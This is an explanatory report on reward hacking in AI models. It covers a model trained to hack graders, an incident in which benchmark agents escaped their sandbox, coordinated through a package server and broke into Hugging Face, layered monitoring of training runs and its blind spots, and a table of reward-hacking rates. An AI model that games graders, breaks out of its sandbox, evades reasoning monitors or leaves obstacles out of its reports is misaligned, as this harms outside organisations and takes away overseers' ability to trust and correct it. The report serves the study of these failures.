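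They tested the resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In one, they told the model that it had access to the real internet but that everything outside the test was off limits, and it attacked another organisation's infrastructure even after describing it as real. In others it stole credentials, tried to take over the grader and broke into outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

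Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaviour would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, sabotaged safety research and hid its goals when asked ordinary questions. Hacker-Opus seems to have learned the narrower lesson of doing whatever the grader rewards, which has little effect when it sees no grader.

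This pattern is less alarming in that most users don't grade a model's answers, but it makes the problem much harder to find. Qi and colleagues say that normal alignment tests would reveal almost nothing wrong with Hacker-Opus. Developers would need tests that reward cheating and make that reward evident to the model. The model's chain of thought did show a strong desire to satisfy the grader, so a monitor reading it would have had ample evidence of the problem. A company that had penalised such remarks might have lost that evidence.

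The comparison with the earlier version suggests that training in the flawed environments caused the attacks. The comparison alone can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effects of other things the model may have learned there, such as persistence or technical skill.

Hacker-Opus is an extreme case, but models from ordinary training show some of the same behaviour. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

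Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend searching environments for loopholes before training, monitoring training transcripts, and using methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the effects of the remaining hacks.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two of these simulations were based on a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software fault to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had no permission to use the internet but found a way out through the server that supplied their software packages. They used the same server as a message board to share discoveries and began looking for solutions elsewhere. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company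 that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for data related to the benchmark.

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. During one run that contributed to the main model involved, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of its tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a previously unknown fault in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. The agent had mentioned a possible "grading integrity issue" in its reasoning before copying the package.

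The benchmark also gave the agents little to gain from honest work. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hard problems also encouraged hacking in Wong and colleagues' coding task.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read online that the benchmark's grader also checked whether a model had exploited the intended fault. Such a grader combines an outcome reward with a process check, like the gate in the section on combining signals. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag to try to satisfy the second condition, rather than returning to the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the grader lacked that condition, so the continued attacks could not have improved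 their scores.

These agents received no training updates during the test, so the incident shows habits they already had. It also shows a limit of process checks. A check can make an honest solution more rewarding than a fake one, but a persistent model that can't solve a task honestly may put more effort into faking a solution.

OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

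### Rewarding a model for stopping

As part of its response, OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The approach combines an outcome reward with process supervision, and lets the model earn reward honestly when a task is impossible.

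OpenAI's summary gives no formula for such a reward, but suppose a model earns 1 for passing, 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and 0 for a false report. On an impossible task, continuing to try honestly earns nothing, and reporting that the task is impossible earns more on average than hacking only if more than half of hacks are detected.

Suppose a task is solvable and the model succeeds on 35% of its honest attempts. If the grader wrongly accepts 80% of false reports that the task is impossible, a false report earns an average reward of 0.4, while an honest attempt earns 0.35. The model then learns to call hard tasks impossible. Developers can make false reports easier to reject by requiring evidence that a program can check, such as the name of a missing file. Proving that a program contains no exploitable fault is much harder.

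### Monitoring every training run

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not turned them on for the evaluations in which the incident occurred. On 29 October 2026, the company said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to Diario TI's article *OpenAI*.

The monitoring starts with cheap checks and uses more computation on suspicious cases:

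1. Probes read the model's activations and flag anything that might be a problem, at the cost of many false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent work, including its reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent can read the full history and run code to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

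OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the probes miss a new hack every time and it appears in 20 separate transcripts, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 transcripts, the chance is over 99%. Random checks of this size are therefore a good way to discover a hack that is becoming common, provided the reviewer recognises it, but they could easily miss a rare one.

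Some evidence supports the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026 through a configuration error. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already used its investigation to make the monitors better at catching that behaviour.

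How developers use the flags also matters. *How we measure alignment* says that OpenAI tracks them during training and uses them to investigate problems and decide whether to continue or change a run. This is closer to a held-out signal than to the penalties that Wong and colleagues tested. OpenAI also limits the damage from undetected hacks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

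### How often released models cheat

The company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI safety tests on 1 December 2026, which it says it funds itself. One of the tests measures how often AI agents exploit loopholes instead of completing their tasks. The results come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*:

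| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once if its rate is 0.8%, and a 98% chance if its rate is 4.1%.

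The differences are too large to dismiss, but they can't show which training method produced them. The models differ in size, age, pretraining data, training environments and rewards, and companies disclose little about any of these. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, credits improvements ranging from the choice of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. It reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better graders might explain anywhere from very little to all of that improvement. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model more than once, changing only one part of the process.

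Cheating rates are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested, and the error could go in either direction. A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the benchmark would underestimate its cheating. A model like Hacker-Opus cheats mainly when it detects a grader, so a benchmark with a visible grader would overestimate its cheating in ordinary use.

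OpenAI has found some evidence that models which often reasoned about how their evaluators would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the opposite might seem more likely. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. That finding concerns warnings and OpenAI's own tests, and it may not hold for Gray Swan's scenarios.

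### Whether falling rates are progress

On an optimistic reading, companies have learned to correct reward hacking. Less than five months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had changed its graders, monitoring and training environments, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in an outside benchmark.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether the company could have made such progress so quickly. It argues that GPT-6 Astra came less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI plausibly trained both in similar ways. If that training made Sol misaligned, it should have done the same to Astra, unless OpenAI quickly found new techniques. This argument depends on a guess about how OpenAI trained the models. Gray Swan's results count against it because they don't depend on OpenAI's own tests, although they can't rule out that the newer models are better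 at recognising what a test is for.

That possibility is hard to dismiss for the model with the lowest rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' system card, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

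A falling rate can also hide a change in the kind of cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes exploits that are more complex and take more steps than earlier ones. In a simple count, a memorised answer and a break-in at another company each register as one hack. The review also cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. This helps monitors, but the other 28% of episodes have no such rationale.

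In November 2026, Christiano warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, a lower measured rate of reward hacking could itself be a result of that gaming. The evidence from companies doesn't settle whether models are hacking less or have learned to game the tests, because both explanations predict better results on tests of known hacks. They differ in what they predict about hacks that nobody has yet thought to test for.

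A more fundamental objection is that reward hacking is built into this kind of training. When developers add a reward model, a process check and a monitor to the test results, the policy still maximises a single number, and that number differs from what they want. Each addition removes some hacks, but a more capable policy searches more widely for the rest. The policy also gets information from the reward on every attempt, while its evaluators ultimately depend on a limited supply of human judgement about difficult cases. If this objection is right, developers who close loopholes one at a time will fall behind, even with help from AI models.

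The objection is strongest when people would disagree about what counts as cheating, which was not the case in the Hugging Face incident. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part. When OpenAI later ran its existing review system on some of the transcripts, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Plain-language evidence that the agents were doing something wrong was available, but no grader or monitor was using it at the time.
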